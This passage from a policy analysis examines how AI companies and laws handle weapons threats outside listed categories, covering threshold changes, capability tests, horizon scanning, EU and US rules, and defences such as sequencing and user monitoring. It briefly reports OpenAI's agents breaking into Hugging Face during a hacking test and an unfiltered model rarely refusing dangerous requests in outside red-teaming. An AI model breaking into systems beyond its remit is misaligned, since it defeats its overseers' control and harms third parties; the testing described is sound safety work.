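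The best defence of the new wording is that it concentrates on the hardest step. If a shortage of specialists stops most teams, faster reading and planning won't get them much closer to a weapon. Mowshowitz partly agrees, and is less worried by modest speed-ups than by models that let people do what they previously couldn't, but also worries about speed-ups of around ten times or more. The graders estimated that about two days' work in the crop exercise replaced 40 to 95 days' work, which is well above ten times, though this was only a guess about a single planning task.

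The timing of the change also looks bad. A threshold is supposed to commit a company before it knows the result, but Anthropic rewrote this one two weeks before releasing a model that might have crossed the old version. Mowshowitz says Anthropic "moved some goalposts" while also taking the danger very seriously. The new safeguards are evidence that it did take the danger seriously. They also show that the company's judgement mattered more than its threshold, which makes its future decisions harder to predict.

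### How OpenAI's threshold compares

OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the work without a person. The thresholds would treat some models differently:

| What the model can do | CB-2 before May 2026 | CB-2 now | OpenAI's Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a world-leading specialist on a capable team | Probably crossed | Crossed | Probably crossed |
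| Make a state's own top specialists ten times faster | Probably crossed | Not crossed | Depends on whether they could have succeeded anyway |
| Supply one missing piece of knowledge | Possibly crossed | Crossed only if the team would otherwise need a top specialist | Crossed if that enables an expert to succeed |
| Make a known, regulated biological agent with no human help | Not crossed, because the weapon isn't new | Not crossed, for the same reason | Crossed |

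OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) includes separate biological tests for the High and Critical ratings. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated both new models, Astra and Sol, High for biology and chemistry.

OpenAI also let an outside group, SecureBio, test Astra, including a version without biological safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological ability compared with earlier models, and no distinct jump. SecureBio also found that an early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused one type of dangerous request. In response, OpenAI supplied an updated version before release that refused every time.

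Two of OpenAI's newer tests concern originality, the ability on which Anthropic's decision largely depended. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of both. In EUREKA-Bench, a model has to invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and each method is scored separately for accuracy and novelty. OpenAI's reason for the test is that a creative model might open up dangerous lines of research that nobody can easily foresee. This comes close to testing for an unspecified threat, but the problems all belong to one field and are of the kind AI already does best, where a computer can check the answers.

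In the other test, Bio-Probe, a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. A model that predicts well could save a research team many failed experiments, so the test addresses the laboratory bottleneck. But with so few results, somebody guessing yes or no at random would get at least 14 right almost one time in ten. OpenAI describes both tests as exploratory.

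### What carries over to unlisted weapons

Testers can measure whether a model replaces experts without specifying a weapon. The crop exercise involved only a defensive problem, and testers could run similar trials in nuclear physics or materials science. They would give generalists a model and a harmless research problem, then compare their work with that of specialists. The results would show in which fields a shortage of experts no longer limits what a team can do. Anthropic tests only AI research for its automated research threshold, so these trials would be a useful addition, but they would need many more specialists than the company has used so far.

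A model could replace every living expert and still miss a new mechanism, because the experts don't know about it either. A perfect substitute for a typical nuclear physicist in 1937 would have accepted Fermi's mistaken explanation of his results. Conversely, a model may not need a wholly original idea to find a danger that specialists have overlooked. Anthropic found it reassuring that Mythos 5 mostly recombined published knowledge, but the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria also worked largely by combining existing knowledge from different fields.

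Other parts of the method depend on knowing the category of weapon. Anthropic can compare a new disease with COVID-19 because it knows how diseases spread and kill. Its reviewers can judge a biological plan because they have worked on similar problems. If a weapon used an unfamiliar mechanism, a company wouldn't know which specialists to ask, and those it chose might dismiss a workable idea because it lay outside their field.

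Knowing the category also lets assessors break the risk into steps. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Anthropic's August risk report, the company estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given threat actor tries to develop such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody then uses or accidentally releases it. Multiplying the highest figures gives one in 500 for each actor. Multiplying the results by about ten actors gives Anthropic's overall range of one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade.

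Mowshowitz thinks several of these numbers are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release. People can debate that figure using the record of laboratory accidents, but for an unlisted weapon they wouldn't know which accidents to count.

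## Horizon scanning and expert idea-gathering

Someone has to think of an unlisted weapon before anyone can decide which accidents to count for it. Organisations can make this more likely through horizon scanning, an organised search for early signs of new threats or technologies, in which they ask many people what worries them and sort the answers carefully. Researchers have used it in conservation, health and biosecurity, and have published enough detail for outsiders to judge how well it works.

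### A scan from start to finish

Many structured scans are based on the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. A later version, IDEA, is named for its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts discuss the issues between two rounds of private scoring, but nobody pushes them to agree. The method is still spreading to new fields. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) introduces it to researchers who run trials for rare diseases.

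*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) used IDEA to look for "novel, plausible and high-impact" issues in biological engineering. Six organisers recruited a panel of 38 people from six continents, 23 from the natural sciences and 15 from the humanities and social sciences. About half had taken part in an earlier scan.

Each panellist then privately submitted two to five issues, which left Kemp's group with 83 after merging duplicates. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), who ran the earlier scan, warn in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* that a broad topic such as the regulation of bioengineering tends to score well but is too vague to guide a decision. They sent their panel one example written at five levels of detail and asked for issues at about the middle level.

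In the next step, panellists anonymously scored every issue from 0 to 1,000 for a mixture of plausibility, novelty and impact, and noted whether they had already heard of it. Some people give higher scores than others, so the organisers converted each score to a z-score:

z = (score − that person's average) / that person's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely a person's scores vary. If one panellist averages 700 and another averages 300, both with a standard deviation of 100, an 800 from the first and a 400 from the second both become z-scores of +1. The organisers averaged the z-scores for each issue and kept the top 41.

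At least two "cynics" then researched each surviving issue, and 25 of the panellists met in Cambridge in October 2019. They discussed each issue for about ten minutes, and whoever had proposed it stayed silent until three others had spoken. Everyone then scored the issues again in private, and the top 20 became the final list. The discussion made a large difference, as 11 of the final 20, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first round.

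Averaging scores has a serious drawback for anyone looking for strange threats. Suppose one specialist thinks an issue is extremely important and gives it a z-score of +3, while the other 37 panellists don't see why it matters and give it −0.2. The average is about −0.1, so the issue ranks below a typical one and may well be dropped. Ida Noddack's correct explanation of Fermi's results might have been rejected in the same way if physicists had voted on it in 1934.

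Organisers have tried two remedies. In the 2017 scan, panellists could rescue issues that were about to drop out, and they saved two. Kemp and colleagues secretly asked two panellists to act as devil's advocates and propose more speculative issues. The two proposed nine, four of which reached the final list. On average, two of the 38 panellists would account for about one of the list's 20 issues.

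### What the scans found and missed

The 2017 panel had 27 members, all based in Britain or the United States, and cut 70 issues to 20. Eric Drexler, who proposed molecular assemblers, co-wrote the paper. Most issues on both final lists concern medicine, farming, regulation or money, since neither panel was looking only for dangers.

Of the issues the 2020 panel identified, the malicious use of advanced neurochemistry comes closest to a new weapon. Cold War researchers had looked for chemicals that attack the central nervous system, but knew only enough to develop sedatives. The panel thought that better neuroscience might let a government make its population more submissive, or stir up resentment in another country. The effect would be new, but the weapon would still be a chemical. The panel separately warned that protein engineering could produce harmful agents "based on novel mechanisms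 of action", without describing any.

Some scans have identified important developments early. The 2017 list included adaptable vaccine technologies for new pandemics, which became important when COVID-19 arrived. According to Kemp and colleagues, annual conservation scans identified microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before the public noticed them.

Neither bioengineering list includes mirror bacteria, although *Science* had printed a warning about them in 1992. If anybody proposed them, they didn't reach the final 20. This is only a partial failure, because mirror life seemed far away and the panels had many other things to consider. But it suggests that scans are better at finding candidates for detailed study than at working out which of them are dangerous. The scientists who eventually recognised the danger of mirror bacteria worked through that one idea in detail with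 specialists from several fields, while a scan allows ten minutes per idea.

### OpenAI's public challenge

In 2023 OpenAI asked the public to describe unusual but plausible dangers, as part of a search for "unknown unknowns" that it later dropped. It offered $25,000 in API credits, which pay for use of its models, for each of the ten best entries. It received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages and graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, the scale of the possible damage, and clarity.

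Roughly 70% of entrants stressed that AI could make malicious people more persuasive, and persuasion was already one of the four categories OpenAI tracked. The winning ideas were more varied, and included setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country, disrupting aircraft by radio and interfering with patients' medicine doses. These are new targets or techniques for sabotage, fraud and hacking. None of the nine titles OpenAI published suggests a new harmful mechanism, and none later became a category in the company's framework.

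The grading may partly explain this. The best entries included proofs of concept and showed why AI worked better than other tools. Rewarding such evidence is a sensible way to filter out fantasy, but nobody can demonstrate a weapon whose mechanism is still undiscovered. The challenge was a reasonable way to find neglected uses of familiar methods, and it cost OpenAI at most $250,000 in credits.

### Letting testers explore

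In open-ended red teaming, testers explore a model without a fixed set of questions and look for anything harmful it might do, so they can find dangers they hadn't imagined. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI listed red teaming by outsiders among the evidence it would use to update its risk scores.

A surprise is most useful when testers can recognise it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, the harm was obvious once people knew of the break-in. But a model's idea for a new weapon might be one paragraph among thousands, and testers would need the right expertise to notice it and a way to check whether it was true. The specialists who reviewed Anthropic's Mythos models came from chemical and biological defence, so they were best placed to notice ideas in those fields. Asking a model for unknown weapons would also be reckless, since a good answer would be dangerous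 to possess. Testers can avoid this by giving the model harmless problems, as Anthropic did with its crop exercise, but they then learn about its abilities rather than about particular threats.

AI could also generate or sort ideas for a panel. This is attractive because AI can sometimes find things nobody told it to look for, as the AI agent did when it spotted an unusual pattern in a virus's DNA. But the agents in the Kirgis study proposed research directions much like those of the human authors. A model trained on what people have written may share many of their blind spots, so adding one to a panel isn't the same as adding an independent thinker. If AI is used to merge similar suggestions, it may also lose the unusual part of an idea by filing it under a familiar heading.

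### Recent exercises on AI and weapons

The largest recent exercise is a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. The 12% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities that Axios reported applies if companies and governments take cost-effective precautions. If they carry on as they are, the experts' average is 21.5%. For a category covering cyberattacks and weapons, including new weapons, the figures are 12% with precautions and 21% without. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm of another kind.

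These experts rated a fixed list of 24 risks from an MIT database, which had condensed 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The panel's agreement or disagreement is therefore weak evidence about dangers missing from those frameworks. The results also don't separate new weapons from malware.

Other exercises have begun with a scenario. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, report on a day-long workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, where about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives discussed five possible futures for AI. One recommendation was to limit AI systems that could help attackers design novel cyber or biological weapons, both of which are familiar categories of weapon. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe two-hour games at RAND in which 10 to 16 players advise the US president during a huge cyberattack that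 turns out to come from uncontrolled AI agents. The organisers had invented this threat beforehand, and the players learned how badly a government would need to identify the attacker, because they wanted very different responses depending on who they thought was responsible.

*Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025) collected new ideas from a panel of 33 people, who proposed 62 issues about military AI and human enhancement and narrowed them to 12. One was that a single hack of soldiers' brain implants might harm hundreds or thousands of people at once, which applies a familiar method to a new target. The workshop took place in June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, but the results did not appear until December 2025, and that delay limits their use for a technology that changes every few months.

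### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Kott and Perconti (2018) tested whether technology can be predicted decades ahead, which people who distrust such lists often assume is impossible. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, they collected 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from works written between 1991 and 2000, including a novel. Ten US Army scientists then scored them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A prediction counted as true if the system had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally, in any technologically developed country.

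The average score was 0.76. Predictions about gathering and processing information, including cyberwarfare, averaged 0.87, while those about physical systems such as guns, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Predictions about weapons that hit targets in direct view were the lowest category, averaging 0.50. The forecasters partly contradicted each other in this category, so a planner reading them in 2000 would have had to guess whom to believe. One expected neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns to be available on vehicles or aircraft, while the novelist expected aircraft to carry both.

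Kott and Perconti also cite a study that found only 14% of technology forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead were successful. Much of the gap between that result and theirs probably comes from the scoring. The study required a technology to arrive close to its predicted date, within six years either way for a 20-year forecast. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that arrived by 2020 and gave partial credit for partial matches.

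Evidence about the Delphi method itself is thinner. In 1981, a panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care over the next 30 years and predicted that half would happen and half wouldn't. Kott and Perconti say that 13 of the predictions were right, while Kemp and colleagues say 14. Coin tosses would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time, so the panel probably did better than chance. IDEA has a good record on shorter-term questions. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that it has helped groups predict accurately which research findings other scientists could reproduce.

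All these results concern the share of listed predictions that came true. For unspecified threats, the more important figure is the share of real developments that somebody had listed. A forecaster could be right about every future tank, aircraft and submarine and still miss a new class of weapon. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that arrived without a forecast, and they consider this a more serious limitation than the difficulty of scoring. They also excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Their study is good evidence that experts can extend known trends in ordinary military technology, but it does not show how often experts anticipate a new class of weapon.

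### Estimating what a list misses

The overlap between two panels' ideas can give a rough estimate of how many ideas both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see how many fish carry marks. If few do, the lake must contain many more fish than were in either catch.

Suppose one panel lists 20 threats, a second lists 15, and six appear on both lists. The second panel has found six of the first panel's 20, or 30%. If it found 30% of all threats, its 15 must be 30% of the total, which is therefore 50:

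estimated total = (20 × 15) / 6 = 50

Together the panels have found 29 different threats (20 + 15 − 6), so about 21 remain. The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. If the panels had found four threats in common instead of six, the estimated total would be 75, and if they had found eight, it would be about 38.

The method assumes that the second panel is no more likely to find a threat the first panel found than one it missed. This is rarely true of experts, even if the panels never meet, because some threats are easier for everyone to think of. Suppose there are 30 much-discussed threats and 50 obscure ones, and each panel finds half of the much-discussed threats and a tenth of the obscure ones. Each panel then lists 15 + 5 = 20 threats. On average, the two lists share 7.5 much-discussed threats and 0.5 obscure ones, or eight in total. The formula gives an estimate of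 20 × 20 / 8 = 50 threats, which is 30 below the true total of 80.

Threats that neither panel could have thought of don't affect the estimate, however many there are, so it is best read as a minimum. But even as a minimum it can be too high if the panels come from very different fields, because a panel of physicists and a panel of biologists might name few of the same threats just because they know different subjects.

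Organisers would also need firm rules for deciding when two threats are the same. In the bioengineering scans, a strict comparison of the two final lists finds about four shared issues, such as vaccines grown in plants, which would imply a total of 100 issues, while a looser comparison finds about eight and implies 50. Neither estimate is reliable, because half of the second panel had worked on the first list, the definition of bioengineering had changed, and panellists were trying to avoid well-known issues. For a useful estimate, the organisers of a weapons scan would have to recruit two separate panels from the start, give them the same instructions and compare everything they proposed, including ideas that were later dropped.

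### The danger of writing threats down

A successful scan for new weapons would produce a list that attackers might find useful. This makes it an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. Even a description without technical detail can be dangerous, because readers learn which of many possible ideas the experts take seriously. Kemp and colleagues put their panel's anonymised score sheets online, which was good practice for a scan mostly about crops and medicine, but a weapons panel couldn't safely do the same.

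Publishing also helps defenders, so the right choice depends on how much they can do with the information. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of discovering a certain threat unaided, and an attack would then succeed 80% of the time, so the risk of a successful attack is 8%. If publication raises the chance of discovery to 15% but lets defenders halve the success rate, the risk falls to 6%. If no defence is possible, publication raises the risk to 12%. These numbers are invented, and nobody would know the real ones for a truly new weapon.

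One option is to give the full description of a threat only to people who can act on it. Frisch and Peierls did this when they sent their memorandum on the atomic bomb to the British government. But restricting circulation can also keep a warning from people who need it. Britain's follow-up report got no further than the head of the American committee. Secrecy also limits who can join a panel. If every member needs a security clearance, the members will probably have similar backgrounds and will be more likely to miss the same things.

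Staged disclosure means telling a few people about a danger first and more people later. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. This works because one company can often fix the problem. With a new weapon, there may be no single organization that can do so, and protecting people could take years. Early stages could still include the few laboratories, suppliers or agencies best able to make the weapon harder to build.

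Publishing details of a threat only alongside a defence is safer if a small group can develop the defence in secret, but it can be the worst choice if the defence depends on many scientists or on public agreement not to do something. Nobody could have built support for avoiding mirror bacteria without explaining what they were. Publication was also relatively safe in that case because nobody was close to making them.

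A panel should choose among these options before it collects any ideas. It can ask members to submit only a threat's general nature and likely scale, then let a few people decide whether to record more detail.

### Whether the lists follow fashion

Critics say, with good evidence, that exercises like these mostly record what experts are already talking about. On average, about 70% of the 2020 bioengineering panel had already heard of each shortlisted issue. Discussion changed the ranking a great deal, but the average for the final list was still 69%. Most entrants in OpenAI's challenge chose persuasion, and Hereth and colleagues warn that their own field is vulnerable to hype.

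*Trouble on the horizon*, a paper on invasive species, defines horizon scanning as a search for weak signals of issues that are absent from current research or exist only at its margins, and argues that a survey of "hot topics" doesn't qualify. By that definition, the rating of 24 AI risks was not a horizon scan, though it may still help governments set priorities.

However, an issue that is familiar to a panel can be new to everyone else. Wintle and colleagues looked for issues that were little known outside biological engineering, and a government that had never heard of them could learn from the results. A scan might also have brought the 1992 warning about mirror bacteria to people able to study it. The criticism is much stronger when organisers present a scan as a search for threats that nobody has thought of, because panellists can submit only what they have thought of.

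The 2020 scan also suggests that devil's advocates could help lists rely less on fashionable topics. On average, only 61% of panellists had heard of each issue the devil's advocates proposed, excluding two well-known ones. Organisers could go further and reserve some places on the final list for issues that few panellists recognise but at least one specialist rates very highly. Many of these would turn out to be wrong, so reserving places makes most sense when a first check takes few resources.

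## Rules and defences that do not depend on naming the threat

If a panel reserves a place on its list for an idea that only one specialist believes in, somebody still has to act on it. Most rules for AI companies require action only on dangers the rules name, though the European Union's rules go further.

### Europe's duty to look for other risks

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires every company using the code to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

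Companies must also look for risks outside those four. They start from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They gather evidence from incident records, near misses and other sources, then decide which risks could come from their model and count as systemic. A systemic risk must arise from the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the chain of businesses that supply and use the model. A weapon that one state built in secret might not meet the last condition, although companies are supposed to settle doubtful cases by considering how likely and how severe the harm would be.

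The Code also lists capabilities that can give rise to systemic risks, and after CBRN it adds "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". A company therefore can't easily argue that other kinds of weapon were outside the scope of its search.

The Code requires a company to define measurable levels of ability for the four specified risks and decide what it will do at each. For any other risk, the company can use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. Unlike OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Code may therefore require a company to assess a danger it can't measure and to justify its decision in some other way.

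The Code's main weakness is the order of its steps. Companies must do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but only when analysing a risk they have already identified. If nobody identifies a risk at the start, testers will find it only by luck.

Companies must describe their search to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, while the public gets at most a summary. Officials therefore receive much of the record an auditor would need, but they may not have time to use it. When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" at the office. They recommended creating a foresight unit and expanding the AI safety unit to 100 staff.

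### Closed lists in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by then, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The definitions of catastrophic risk in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) are almost identical. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do at least one of the following:

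- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

Under this definition, both laws cover the risk from a weapon outside CBRN if the model commits the murders by itself, but not if a person uses the model's advice to build the weapon, however many people it could kill.

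California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, but only those that determine which models and companies the law covers. In New York, a new state office must publish an annual report from 2028 that can recommend changes to any part of New York's law (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The office can also make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). But an agency normally can't widen a definition that the legislature wrote, so adding other weapons would probably take a new law.

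Critics of SB 53 want it to do more about the risks it already names. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law should require developers to reduce those risks. Large developers must publish a description of their safeguards and follow it, but they decide how strong the safeguards are. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That defence is fair for the listed dangers, but the California and New York definitions don't require even transparency about a new kind of weapon in human hands.

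### What companies' own policies add

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 defines systemic risk more broadly than California does, covering foreseeable and material risks of severe harm without limiting them to particular weapons. But OpenAI says the framework "currently addresses" four categories, the same four that the Code specifies. Its highest CBRN level, like the older Critical threshold, covers novel threats, but only CBRN ones.

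The public framework doesn't show whether OpenAI looked for other risks and found none, or didn't look very hard. The company promises to reassess the framework at least once a year, and several senior staff, including the head of its Preparedness team, can propose changes at any time. If OpenAI made a material change, such as adding a risk category, it would have to publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

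Anthropic's policy defines catastrophic risk by its effects, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that states its criteria for choosing which threat models to assess. The report must cover at least the threats in the policy's table, which are known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

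This duty is useful because outsiders can compare the criteria with the choices. If Anthropic said it assessed every threat capable of killing millions of people, a critic could name one it had left out. But the company could meet the requirement by saying it assesses whatever its experts consider most serious, which would be much harder to check. The policy does not require a systematic search for new threats. It provides for a third party to check roughly once a year whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures, but not whether its conclusions are sound.

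### The older duty to review new weapons

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, contains a more general rule. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States hasn't, but it has reviewed its weapons since 1974.

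Article 36 works without a list of weapons because reviewers can apply general principles. The law of war prohibits any weapon that causes unnecessary suffering or cannot be directed at a military target, however it works. Reviewers could therefore reject a weapon that no treaty mentions, even while diplomats at the United Nations were arguing about whether unnamed weapons could be banned.

The rule depends on conditions that may not hold for a weapon invented with AI. It binds only states, so it puts no duty on a company or a terrorist group. Officials must also recognise the thing as a weapon and know enough about its effects to judge it. German officials would have had nothing to review while Schrader was still looking for insecticides. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, so the rule relies heavily on good faith. Even an honest review covers only whether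 using a weapon would be lawful, not whether the world would be safer without it.

### One discovery under six rules

Suppose a scientist at a civilian laboratory asks an AI model to explain an odd result. Working with the model, the scientist finds that the effect could kill large numbers of people in a way that isn't chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or digital. The scientist tells the model's developer before anyone has been harmed. A year later, somebody else gets similar help from the model and kills 100 people.

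| Rule | When the developer hears of the mechanism | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Reassess the model and update the report to the AI Office, if the risk is systemic | First report within 10 days of learning that the model was involved |
| SB 53 | No duty | No duty, unless the model escaped control or another listed incident occurred |
| RAISE Act | No duty | As in California |
| OpenAI's framework | Staff can treat it as a safety incident and propose a new category | Investigate, and report if the law requires it or it seems advisable |
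| Anthropic's policy | Apply its stated criteria in the next Risk Report, within six months | Explain any change to its assessment in a later Risk Report |
| Article 36 | No duty until a state studies the effect as a weapon | No duty, if the attacker is a private person |

The Code has the most effect at the earlier stage. The discovery undermines the developer's reasons for calling the model's risks acceptable, so the developer must repeat the assessment. If it can't show that the new risk is acceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. The Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for updating the report, so a slow company could take months. The developer must then send the update to the AI Office within five business days of the update's approval.

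California and New York could close most of this gap by extending their definitions to any weapon with comparable effects, as the UN did in 1948. Capability tests should still use lists, because such a definition wouldn't tell developers what to test for. But the reporting rules should also cover unlisted attacks, since an attack that kills 100 people can be recognised without a threat model.

### Detecting any unusual illness

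Some defences can also work without a description of the weapon. Metagenomic sequencing, for example, reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, whereas a standard laboratory test for a disease looks for one known germ. Software then searches the results for sequences that are unfamiliar or becoming more common.

Chinese scientists used this method on lung fluid from a patient admitted to a Wuhan hospital on 26 December 2019. By 5 January they had the genome of a previously unknown virus that turned out to cause COVID-19. The method identified the threat within days, but only after people had become seriously ill, and it did not prevent the pandemic.

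Testing sewage could give earlier warning because it doesn't depend on anyone seeing a doctor, but very little of the genetic material in sewage would come from the new germ. As an invented example, suppose it accounts for one fragment in ten million. Reading a billion fragments would find about 100 of them. If infections double every four days, a laboratory that read eight times as many fragments would find 100 of them 12 days sooner, because 12 days is three doublings. Those days could be very valuable, but somebody has to pay for the sequencing every week, including in years when no new germ appears.

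Sequencing would not detect a chemical, and the usual equipment can't read mirror DNA. Health officials can cover more possibilities by watching for unusual patterns of illness, whatever the cause. In 1981, American officials noticed what became known as AIDS partly because doctors were ordering surprising amounts of a rarely used drug. By then the virus had been spreading in the country for about ten years. This kind of monitoring works best when people fall ill quickly and in an unusual way.

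Monitoring sewage would hinder legitimate science very little, and researchers who study ordinary diseases would benefit from the data. The main drawbacks are expense, false alarms and risks to privacy, since sewage also contains human DNA.

### Restricting the strongest research tools

Graded access means giving everyone a limited version of a model and letting vetted users do more, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. The EU Code suggests it as a safeguard, along with expanding access gradually after release and not offering the model for download at first.

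To guard against a weapon that is on no list, companies would have to restrict general abilities rather than particular subjects. A company might let anyone ask scientific questions but vet users before letting them have a model run a research project for days or control laboratory equipment. Far fewer people would then be able to use the model to develop something new.

There is little direct evidence of how much vetting would reduce the danger. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, who had permission to work with the bacteria. Vetting can keep out strangers, but it is less effective against trusted insiders. It also does nothing once someone can download an equally good model. The Code's rules on protecting models from theft reflect this problem, since they don't apply to a model weaker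 than one already available for download.

This defence would burden legitimate science more than disease monitoring would. If 200,000 honest scientists applied and the checks wrongly rejected 5%, 10,000 of them would be denied the tool. They would probably include many students, independent researchers and people at little-known universities, who have the most trouble proving who they are. Restrictions on general research would also affect fields that have nothing to do with weapons. The Code encourages narrower safeguards that preserve useful medical abilities, while acknowledging that they take more technical effort. But when the threat is unspecified, nobody knows which abilities a narrow safeguard should block. A reasonable compromise would be to restrict only the few most powerful functions, and to give applicants a quick decision and a right of appeal.

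### Monitoring for harmful intent

A company can also look for signs of a user's intent. Asking how to kill as many people as possible, or how to hide a project from the police, is a warning sign even if the reviewer doesn't understand the science. OpenAI uses automated detection, human review and investigations after release, and it thinks this kind of monitoring may work better against harmful manipulation than tests before release. The same could be true of other dangers that are hard to test for in advance.

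Monitoring users is difficult because almost all of them are innocent. Suppose 100 of a company's 100 million users are planning mass harm. A monitor that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will produce about 100,000 false alarms, or more than 1,000 for each attacker it catches.

If each case took ten minutes to review, nine or ten people could review them all in a year. The effect on innocent users is a bigger concern. A short human review that they never notice does limited harm, although it intrudes on their privacy. Automatically blocking them all would be much worse, and would fall heavily on toxicologists, biodefence researchers and novelists.

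Careful attackers will hide their intent, and people who discover a weapon by accident, as Schrader did, have no harmful intent to detect. Monitoring is therefore most useful against people who are careless or in a hurry, and it works only on models that the company runs itself.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

Companies can learn from one another's mistakes only if they hear about them. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at other airlines. The United States then set up a confidential system, run by NASA, where pilots from every airline could report near misses without having to know in advance which kind of mistake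 would matter.

AI incident rules concentrate on harm that has already happened. Under the EU Code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, and both require a warning within 24 hours if a listed incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. This reduces companies' paperwork but also removes some early warnings of the kind that made the aviation system valuable. The EU Code handles near misses better, because they can oblige a company to update its risk assessment.

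Information also has to reach other governments. California and New York can both pass reports to other agencies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these reports confidentially through an existing platform for financial regulators.

Companies may stay silent if they expect a report to lead to a lawsuit or help a competitor. The Code therefore states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and both states exempt reports from their public-records laws. The scientist who discovered the mechanism may worry instead that officials might want to suppress research that also has peaceful uses. When outside experts test a model, the Code lets the company delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because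 publishing would materially increase the risk. A similar rule would suit scientists who report dangerous discoveries, as long as someone other than the developer decided when a longer delay was justified.
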